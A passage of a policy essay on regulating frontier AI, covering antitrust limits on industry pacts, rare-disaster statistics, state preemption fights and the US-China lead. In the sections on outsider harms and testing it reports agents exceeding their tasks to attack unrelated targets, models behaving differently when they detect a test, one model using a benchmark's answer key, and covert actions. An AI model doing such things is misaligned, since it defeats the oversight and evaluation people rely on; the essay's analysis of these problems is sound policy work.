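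Dropping government oversight answers much of Sacks's complaint, but FINRA depends on that oversight to work. Without it, a developer that failed a test could resign. FINRA has thousands of members and can survive losing one, but in a group of three, the other two would have to choose between publicly condemning the developer and keeping the group together.

A public body could back the new authority as the NRC backed INPO. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the NRC, it cannot shut anything down, and its independence is in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Only Congress could give the industry's authority a stronger partner, by creating a new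 body or giving the centre new powers.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

Developers who wanted a firm agreement would also face antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models for six months would limit what they sell, and customers could claim that it had raised prices or denied them a better product.

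A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. It held that people who think competition is harmful in their trade must ask Congress to change the law and can't restrict competition by private agreement. People who fear a race to the bottom in AI make much the same argument, so a court would probably reject it if AI developers used it to defend a similar agreement.

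Agreements about how to test a model carry much less antitrust risk. Rivals can usually share safety research, report accidents to each other and write technical standards, as long as they don't use this work to shut out competitors. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring did this in 1980 by packing a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield one of them from a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust claim. If the AI authority set a test that only its founders could afford, Cohere might bring a similar case.

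Competition law can even protect competition to exceed legal standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. An AI safety pact could similarly discourage extra precautions if developers treated its minimum standard as a maximum.

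A company does not break antitrust law by pausing on its own or by following a rival's example without any agreement. Companies that want to coordinate can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. SEC supervision gives FINRA some similar protection.

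Ion (2026) reports in *Marile companii AI pregătesc un nou sistem de control* that the AI authority might need special legislation for the same reason, and that Hassabis's version could coordinate a slowdown if progress outran safety work. The authority would be most exposed to an antitrust claim if it coordinated a slowdown. So the developers can probably agree on how to test their models without waiting for Congress, but they would be unwise to agree on how long to hold models back unless the government permits it.

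## Where AI differs from factories and aircraft

An AI model is not much like a cotton mill or an airliner, as opponents of binding rules can point out. But a difference counts against the comparison only if it changes something a rule depends on, such as what an inspector can check. Some differences make the case for AI law stronger than the case for factory law was, and others mainly affect which law to write.

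### People with no contract

A miner could ask for extra pay for a dangerous job, look for a safer one, or join a strike. These efforts often failed, but they put some pressure on employers. Most people exposed to AI risk have no dealings with the developer. In the July attack on Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and acted against unrelated targets. Nobody at those targets could have bargained with OpenAI over a risk they didn't know about. Developers' employees can resign or sign a public letter, but they bear only a small part of the danger.

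Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for binding rules, although it would exist even without a race between developers. A critic can reply that outsiders have remedies too. They can vote, which children in the mills couldn't, and they can sue. But people abroad can't vote in American elections, and those who sue can recover only what the developer can pay.

The nuclear industry has the same problem with large accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one on liability. Nuclear liability laws often make a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limit how much the operator owes, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Victims can expect some money, but once the damage passes the limit, the operator has no further financial reason to reduce it. Liability alone therefore suits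 smaller AI harms better than the largest ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under proposals by Anthropic's head, Amodei, a developer could still owe damages after obeying every safety rule.

### Three hundred quiet years

Industrial accidents were frequent enough to count, but the gravest AI harms may have no precedent. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model that could foreseeably and soon cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that, judging by the developers' own incident reports, AI has not yet caused damage on that scale or widespread deaths.

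A few years without a disaster say very little about a rare one. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1% every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is 0.99ⁿ. To rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, the quiet period has to be so long that it would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298 years.

The four years since ChatGPT's launch without an AI catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 53%. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% would take about 300 years without one, so the record would have to begin around 1728, before England had a cotton mill. Even that record would be reassuring only if the risk stayed the same, and each new model may change it.

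Risk is much easier to judge from accident records when accidents are common, as they were in mining. At the American death rate of around 1900, a mine with 1,000 men would have averaged three deaths a year, with about a 5% chance of none. A year without a death would therefore have been as strong evidence against that death rate as 300 years without a disaster would be against a 1% yearly risk of one.

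Regulation by trial and error depends on that kind of evidence. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress could see what had gone wrong and change the law. With the gravest AI harms, the first error might be the disaster that the law was meant to prevent. A fall in the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would also take centuries to show in the record, so nobody could tell from it whether a law had worked, and insurers would have to guess their premiums.

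Critics of binding rules can use the same calculation. They can argue that if a record without serious accidents can't rule out a 1% risk, it can't show that the risk is near 1% either. Supporters are then asking companies to bear a definite cost for a benefit that nobody can measure. This is a fair objection to any argument that simply asserts a number. Supporters need other evidence, such as what models can do in tests and how often safeguards fail.

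The best reply is to count near misses. If one in every 100 escapes from a developer's control leads to a disaster, a 1% yearly risk of disaster means about one escape a year. Three years without an escape would then be enough to rule out a risk that high. Nobody knows the real ratio, which could get worse as models improve, but the break-ins of 2026 show that escapes are common enough to study. One of the works that Hatz reviews recommends that developers decide in advance which events they have to report. A company that decides afterwards can always find a reason not to count its own accident.

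The rarity of disasters is therefore a reason to require incident reports and some proof of safety before anything goes wrong. Hatz describes a proposal for such proof, called affirmative safety, which is borrowed from nuclear regulation. A developer would have to show that its work keeps certain risks below preset limits. The difficulty is how a developer could show this.

### Doors, guards and test results

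An inspector at the Triangle factory could have checked whether the exit door was locked, but an AI examiner has to predict how a model will behave on untried tasks from how it behaves on a sample. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that cues revealing a test can affect what an AI model does. Anthropic found internal signs that its models recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, the model took more covert actions. None of this requires the model to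 be aware in any deep sense.

The paper gives an example of how this could make a legal limit ineffective. Suppose the law allows a model to scheme, meaning secretly work against its instructions, in at most 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, so the regulator approves it. If the test setting itself lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, two and a half times the limit. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all underestimate the rate.

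It isn't clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its safety results. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If a model suspected a test in a fifth of its episodes, a gap of that size would lower its measured rate of unsafe behaviour only from 39% to 36%. The suspicion may not have caused the gap. In one episode the model noted that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then poured the dangerous liquid anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about a possible test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. But it also cites evidence that models can act more safely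 in tests without mentioning them, which a count of remarks would miss.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. A law based on testing has to specify whether a developer may release a model that evaluators cannot assess. Allowing release would let developers benefit from having such a model, whereas forbidding it would give them a reason to help evaluators build better tests.

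Regulators have faced this kind of problem before. New York's factory commissioners made unannounced visits, which let them find children hidden in lifts. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road, and the European Union kept its emissions limits and later made road tests compulsory. The comparison is imperfect, because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made the cars behave differently in tests, whereas a developer may train a model that behaves better in tests without intending it or ever finding out.

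Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If an examiner gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model can write one, however it behaves elsewhere. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the examiner may have asked in the wrong way. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly argue that the problem may undermine claims about how often a model will do something, but not claims that it can.

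A regulator can refuse a model that fails a safety test with some confidence, but should be wary of treating a pass as proof of safety, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. This weakens the case for relying on pre-market approval alone, but it weakens the case for inspection much less. An inspector inside the company can look at training records, security and the developer's own incident logs, which do not change when someone examines them.

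### Eleven years or five weeks

Parliament passed the second of the main factory acts eleven years after the first. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks up to 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). All four belonged to the Gemini 4 generation, so this count exaggerates the pace. But a developer that released a new model every four months would still release 33 in eleven years.

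Amodei writes in his June essay that Anthropic learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily put 95% of the effort into things that hardly mattered, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy, but he notes that changing a law is much harder. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Legislators who wait to learn which rules they need may then find the technology harder to control.

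The speed at which AI changes is a strong argument against putting detailed tests in a statute, but a weaker one against a regulator that can change the tests itself. For example, the steamboat inspectors of 1852 adopted a fog-signal rule and were suspending pilots under it four months later.

Another option is to slow the technology to a pace that regulators can follow. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build later ones. According to Freedom Bunker, his November essay compares this wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from accelerating. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four steps a year, however fast the research becomes. A 60-day wait allows about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself allows 26. The limit would hardly affect today's pace, but it would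 slow development considerably if AI could build its successor in a week.

A fixed wait is only partly like a control rod, because reactor operators move the rods in response to measurements, whereas the wait is the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait, which would make it more like a control rod if the agency had something reliable to measure.

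### One machine, many uses

An aircraft has one purpose, so the Federal Aviation Administration can specify what it must do safely and in what weather. The same AI model may help with a tax return, a drug trial and a break-in. No examiner can test every use, so a general certificate of safety would mean very little.

AI models are general-purpose, which weakens the comparison with aircraft, but other general-purpose machines have had binding rules. A steam boiler could drive a boat, a mill or a locomotive. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state set up a board to write boiler rules, which covered pressure and construction regardless of what the boiler was driving. These rules worked because the danger was much the same wherever a boiler was used, whereas the danger from an AI model depends heavily on what someone asks it to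 do.

A legislator can deal with this by naming the dangers. Amodei would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Existing law would cover a wrong answer about tax. Naming the dangers gives examiners less to test, but a model could pass every compulsory test and still do a kind of harm that Congress hadn't thought of. Amodei also wants lighter regulation of some products AI helps to make, including medicines, because he worries more there that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss a danger.

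### The cost of waiting

A guard on a machine cost money but didn't keep anything valuable off the market, whereas a rule that delays AI might. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. As with slow drug approval, nobody can identify the victims of such a delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and that a rule delays them all by 90 days. Almost 250,000 people would die because of the delay. If the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent would kill 100 million people, the delay would save more lives on average than it loses when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. People who disagree about AI law often disagree about whether a delay would achieve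 that much, and they can't settle it from the accident record, as the quiet years show.

The example probably exaggerates the harm from Amodei's own proposal. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during the wait. Drug approval, which takes years anyway, may also be the bottleneck. Amodei suggests that regulators should prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. If that saved 90 days, patients would lose nothing by the wait. An accident can also cause a longer delay than a precaution would, as happened with the 737 MAX.

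Still, this difference weakens the case for a broad or open-ended restriction more than any other. It favours rules with a fixed time limit, and it means the regulator should have to say what it will learn during the wait. A ninety-day wait in which nobody examines the model would have the same drawbacks as a ninety-day review but achieve almost nothing.

### How people choose their comparisons

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by legal researcher Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of describing AI, from a product to a brain to a weapon of mass destruction. Maas doesn't think any of them is simply right or wrong, but each draws attention to some policies and away from others. Describing AI as a product makes product safety law seem to fit, but Maas warns that this can lead people to overlook dangers that arise while the company is still developing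 the model.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and involved no customer, so a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered it. The comparison with aircraft doesn't account for this kind of harm, because an unfinished airliner can't attack another company. InfoCom reports that Amodei's proposed risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release.

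*Regulating AI* (2026) found that many reports by American state committees relied on inconsistent metaphors where they needed precise definitions. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* cites Maas's advice that regulators ask what a metaphor hides as well as what it highlights. The influence of metaphors has limits, though. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured it.

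Critics often object to the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is software with uses everywhere, and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies have failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failure she cites is that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that developers shouldn't delay safety work until just before they build powerful AI in the hope that secrecy will give them time to do it.

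Hatz's defence is sound, but none of those three uses shows that a nuclear rule would work for AI. Showing that would require AI to resemble nuclear technology, at least in whatever made the rule work. She also reviewed only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so her sample leans towards researchers who had already found the comparison helpful. And there has been only one nuclear age, which makes it hard to separate the effects of policy from luck.

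Critics of Amodei have another objection to the aircraft comparison. Certification makes sense only if engineers know how to build a safe aircraft, and thezvi doubts that good engineering and moderate caution can make advanced AI acceptably safe. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h.

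Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. How much a slower pace would help depends on how early tests and near misses can reveal a danger, and the evidence on both is incomplete. Engineers in the 1830s could study poorly understood boiler explosions by blowing up boilers in a quarry, but researchers couldn't safely study an AI disaster that way if nobody could contain it.

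Amodei himself thinks weaponizable nuclear materials may become a better comparison than aircraft, because the most powerful systems could threaten humanity. He doesn't want to regulate for that threat yet, because rules written too early may address the wrong danger. Hatz sees a similar problem for researchers, because the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can study it.

If he is right about the change, the law would have to control who may train and hold such a model. Several of the works in Hatz's review propose to do this by controlling advanced chips, much as governments control enriched uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Recovering stolen uranium also removes the danger, but a thief may still have copies of a recovered model, and the government can't know how many.

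## Rivals outside the law's reach

A Massachusetts law can bind every cotton mill in the state, but the owners still have to compete with mills in North Carolina. American states faced this problem when they regulated child labour, and countries faced it when they regulated dangerous matches. In the United States, each state may write its own rules for AI developers, who also have competitors in China that no American law binds directly.

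### Goods made by children

In 1916 Massachusetts kept children out of factories until they were 14, while North Carolina let them start at 12. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, but judges of the time didn't think this covered manufacturing. So the Keating-Owen Act of that year banned goods from interstate trade if the factory had employed a child under 14 in the previous 30 days, or employed one of 14 or 15 for more than eight hours a day.

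Roland Dagenhart, whose two young sons worked in a mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the law, and in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Supreme Court sided with him five to four. The government had argued that lax states were competing unfairly with strict ones. Justice Day answered for the majority that many local laws and conditions give one state an economic advantage over another, and that Congress has no general power to even out such advantages. He reasoned that Congress could ban lottery tickets or impure food from interstate trade because they did harm once they arrived, but that cloth made by a child was as harmless as any other. Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that a state could do as it liked within its borders but that Congress could set the terms once the state's products crossed them.

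Congress then put a 10% tax on the profits of firms that employed children, and the Court struck that down too, in 1922. Too few states ratified a constitutional amendment proposed in 1924. In 1933 the cotton industry accepted a minimum age of 16 as part of a code that bound all the mills, but two years later the Court ended the federal programme behind it.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, like the 1916 law, kept goods out of interstate trade if their makers employed under-age children. It also set a minimum wage and required overtime pay beyond a set number of hours. Prosecutors charged Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber manufacturer, with paying less than the minimum. In *United States v. Darby* (1941) a unanimous Court upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*, which had rejected the argument about unfair competition in 1918. Justice Stone accepted that argument, reasoning that Congress could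 stop interstate trade from spreading competition based on substandard labour conditions because such competition injured both the trade and the states it connected.

The Court accepted Congress's account of that competition without measuring it. Every state already had some child labour law by 1918, so the competition hadn't eliminated standards entirely. Most of the decline in child labour came before 1938, and the Act left out most farm work. These cases are good evidence that it can be hard to get the power to bind all competitors, but they don't do much to show that this minimum standard changed much.

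### Company charters

In his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described a purer race between states, one "not of diligence but of laxity". Nineteenth-century states had limited how big a company could grow and what business it could do. New Jersey and then Delaware loosened these limits and collected fees from the companies that came to them for charters. Other states gave up their own limits because a company could get its charter elsewhere and still trade with their residents, so keeping the limits cost a state money and protected nobody.

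The charter race was easy to start because the rules depended on where a company registered. A state that regulates what companies sell within its borders is in a stronger position, because a company that moves its office must still comply or give up its customers there.

Scholars still dispute whether the charter race did any harm. William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote in 1974 that Delaware had led a race to the bottom at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with a bad charter, so managers had a reason to choose a good one. Winter's answer depends on investors being able to judge the charter before they buy, much as the extra pay for dangerous work depends on workers knowing about the danger.

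### Revesz's objection

In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged the idea of a race between states. He was writing about pollution, but his argument applies to safety rules in general.

Suppose a mill will settle in whichever state offers it the better deal. A loose pollution rule would save the mill $3 million a year and do residents $4 million of extra harm. A state that wants the mill could loosen the rule, or it could keep the rule and cut the mill's taxes by $3 million. The mill gains the same either way, but residents lose $4 million if the rule is loosened and $3 million if the tax is cut, so a sensible state cuts the tax. Competition between states then leaves the pollution rule where residents want it. Revesz compares states competing to attract firms with firms competing to sell a product, and sees no more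 reason to expect a bad result from the first than from the second.

His second argument is that a federal floor wouldn't help even if there were a race. A state that may no longer offer loose pollution rules can offer low taxes, weak unions or lenient factory inspection instead, so residents still give something up to get the mill. To stop the competition altogether, Congress would have to take over almost everything states do.

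There is some evidence for this in the history of the South. In 1936 Mississippi began letting towns borrow money to build factories for companies that would move there. Cotton manufacturing kept shifting from New England to the South after the federal government set minimum standards for wages and child labour, so those standards didn't end the competition for mills.

The first part of the argument fails when the people harmed don't count in the state's decision. If only half of the $4 million falls on the state's voters, a loose rule costs them $2 million and a tax cut costs them $3 million, so the state loosens the rule. Revesz accepts this for pollution that crosses state lines, and supports federal rules there. He also draws on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, who found that competition leads states to set the right standard if they don't have to tax capital.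 If they do, each new mill brings in revenue, and states loosen their standards to attract more mills. Kirsten Engel surveyed state officials in the 1990s and found that fear of losing industry had influenced environmental standards in a substantial number of states, though officials may overestimate how readily companies move.

The second part has a weakness too, because some forms of competition do less damage than others. A tax cut moves $3 million from residents to the mill with no net loss, while the loose rule gives the mill $3 million and takes $4 million from everybody else. Pushing states from loose rules towards tax cuts is an improvement even if they compete as hard as before. Congress can also block several forms of competition at once, as it did in 1938 with wages, hours and child labour.

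The exception Revesz allows matters more for AI than his general argument, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt live outside the state where its developer works.

### White phosphorus matches

Matches made with white phosphorus were cheap and would light on any rough surface, but the fumes poisoned the workers who made them. The fumes slowly rotted the jawbone, often entering through a decayed tooth. Surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw, and some patients died. Doctors had described the disease by the 1840s. In 1898 two French chemists patented a match that used phosphorus sesquisulphide instead. It also lit on any rough surface but didn't cause the disease.

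The safer match cost slightly more to make, and in a competitive trade in cheap goods, a small increase can wipe out the profit. Suppose a manufacturer sells $100 worth of matches that cost $96 to make. If the new ingredient raises that cost by 5%, to $100.80, a $4 profit becomes an 80-cent loss unless rivals switch as well.

In 1906 seven European countries, including France, Germany and Italy, signed a convention in Bern that banned white phosphorus matches. An earlier draft would have taken effect only if Japan, a big exporter, joined too. The final version dropped that condition but banned imports and sales as well as manufacture. Japanese factories could keep using white phosphorus, but they couldn't sell the matches in the countries that had signed.

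The United States stayed out, partly because of the same doubts about federal power over factories. In 1910 the labour reformer John Andrews published an investigation that found more than 100 cases of the disease in American match factories. A state that acted alone risked losing its match factory to a neighbour. Congress therefore used its power to tax. A 1912 act taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, which made them too expensive to sell, and banned their import and export.

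Diamond Match, the largest American match producer, supported the bill and owned the American patent on the safer ingredient. Opponents objected that the bill would give it a monopoly. Diamond gave up the patent in 1911, which removed the best argument against the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same suspicion when they ask for rules, and they could answer it by giving smaller rivals their testing methods.

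Matches were an unusually easy case. A good, cheap substitute existed, and a chemist could test a box bought in a shop without visiting the factory. A country that banned the matches also protected its own workers whatever Japan did, and risked only some trade. None of this is true of frontier AI. The last difference is probably the most important, because an agent that escapes from a developer in one country can attack computers in another, whereas the match workers' jaw disease couldn't spread abroad. A common rule for AI therefore has to cover foreign rivals to protect people at home, as well as to protect companies from being undercut.

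### The International Labour Organization

The peace treaty of 1919 made this kind of cooperation permanent. It included the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose preamble explains that a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle to other nations that want to improve theirs. Delegates from governments, employers and unions vote on conventions, but a convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

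The ILO's first convention limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany did so too, and neither ever has. France behaved like a developer in the assurance case, but the ILO could not assure it that Britain and Germany would ratify.

Enforcement is also weak against countries that do ratify. Another member can complain, and the ILO can appoint a commission of inquiry. The 1919 constitution let such a commission suggest economic measures against a country that broke a convention. No commission ever did, and amendments in 1946 replaced this power with a vaguer one. The ILO first used the new power in 2000, when it asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labour there. The phosphorus convention had a more practical sanction, since countries that did not join lost customers automatically.

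### State AI laws and preemption

New York's AI law covers models that developers offer in the state, so a company can't avoid it by moving to Texas. That makes a race between states like the one for company charters less likely. Opponents worry instead that one large state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, quotes two critics, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who fear that one state's view of the right balance between risk and progress "may not be representative of the country as a whole".

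Much of the visible pressure to weaken state laws has come from the federal government and companies. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a version that requires little more than notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

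Congress and the Trump administration have both considered ways to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would freeze state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws, but the privacy group EPIC argues that the commission has no power to override them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

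The leading bill now is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces this with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. She hasn't released the full text, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Any law will need some Republican votes. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number normally needed to end debate on a bill and far short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto.

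People who appeal to the history of child labour should prefer a federal floor, because the 1938 Act was one. It stopped states from undercutting each other but let them set higher minimum wages. The industry objects that a floor leaves companies with up to 50 different sets of extra rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes, so the figure is a poor guide to what complying with different rules would cost.

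At a debate on 1 December, the trade group's head, Matt Schruers, argued more persuasively that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports Schruers's example of state laws that require companies to verify users' ages but limit the personal information they can use for this. Doug Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill, wanted Congress to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states, which is close to the division Revesz's exception implies. Fiefia also objected to any freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

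Salib would have states legislate without waiting for Congress. He points out that the first state law can't create a patchwork, that other states can copy it, and that Congress can still step in if the laws begin to conflict. He wrote this before any state had such a law, and his argument is somewhat weaker now that several do. But he also predicted that Congress wouldn't act soon, and a year and a half later it still hasn't.

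### Whether rules hand the lead to China

Trump objects to slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Sacks makes a similar argument, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). If AI can soon build its own successors, a country that gave up a lead of a few months for a safety test might never get it back. China has binding AI rules, including security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, but they deal largely with content and wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from overtaking a paused American one.

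In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this reasoning rests on three false assumptions: that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation substantially, and that going faster without them makes a country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he thinks a country that drops its safety rules makes a permanent sacrifice for an advantage that soon disappears. If either country does this, the other also becomes more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

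The speed at which the gap closed can support either side. If a lead lasts only months, deregulating to get one achieves little, but a delay of a few months may also be enough to lose it. Abiri is more convincing about the second premise, at least for mild rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists duties such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing for help with mass-casualty attacks, and argues that they cost very little compared with a training run. That argument doesn't extend to a compulsory wait, because its purpose is to cause delay.

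Estimates of the gap also depend on the unit. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Most American and British estimates are in months. Both can be right. If the best American model scores 90 on a test, a Chinese one scores 87, and the best score rises by half a point a month, the Chinese model is about 3% and six months behind.

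DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to CFR. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, put the same model about eight months behind. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for Chinese models that anyone can download. That gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Developers may keep their best models private for months, so gaps measured from public releases could understate the real ones.

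American export controls on chips are a large part of the reason. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind. In an August report, IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about eight months. It said China still got chips through approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and computers rented abroad. The White House says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips in Thailand.

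In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such rentals, and Congress is considering tighter chip laws. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. IFP thinks that stronger action on both might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case.

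### How much lead a delay uses up

If the United States is seven months ahead and China continues at the same pace, Anthropic's six-week pause would still leave a lead of about five and a half months, even if every other American developer paused too.

A review before each release also shortens the American lead only once. If the law makes developers hold every finished model for 90 days but lets them train the next one in the meantime, each American release comes three months later. The delays don't add up, so a seven-month lead shrinks to four months and stays there.

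Amodei's compulsory wait before a new model helps to build the next one could cost more, because its delays could add up. If each generation takes four months and all work on the next one stops during the wait, a 90-day wait stretches four months of progress over seven. The United States then loses three-sevenths of a month of its lead every month, and a seven-month lead lasts

7 ÷ (3/7) ≈ 16 months.

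| Wait with each new model | American speed | Seven-month lead lasts, if China keeps its speed | If China slows by half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 67 months | 134 months |
| 60 days | 67% | 21 months | 42 months |
| 90 days | 57% | 16 months | 33 months |

These figures are pessimistic because developers could keep using older models during the wait. If they lost only half of the 90 days, the lead would last about 26 months even if China kept its speed. If the lead started at two years, IFP's best case, it would last about 56 months even with the full 90 days lost with each generation. But if AI speeds up research so much that a generation takes one month, a 90-day wait would cut American progress to a quarter of its former speed, and a seven-month lead would be gone in nine months.

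The last column of the table matters because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. It puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow so closely. Besides distillation, Chinese developers can copy published techniques and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies held back their models six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. But a release delay wouldn't prevent an accident before release, like the attack on Hugging Face.

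Computing power offers another way to estimate how much a safety rule would shorten the American lead. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months before accounting for distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that holds, a rule that moved half of the American developers' computing power from capability research to safety would eventually shorten their lead by about three months, which is far less than half of it.

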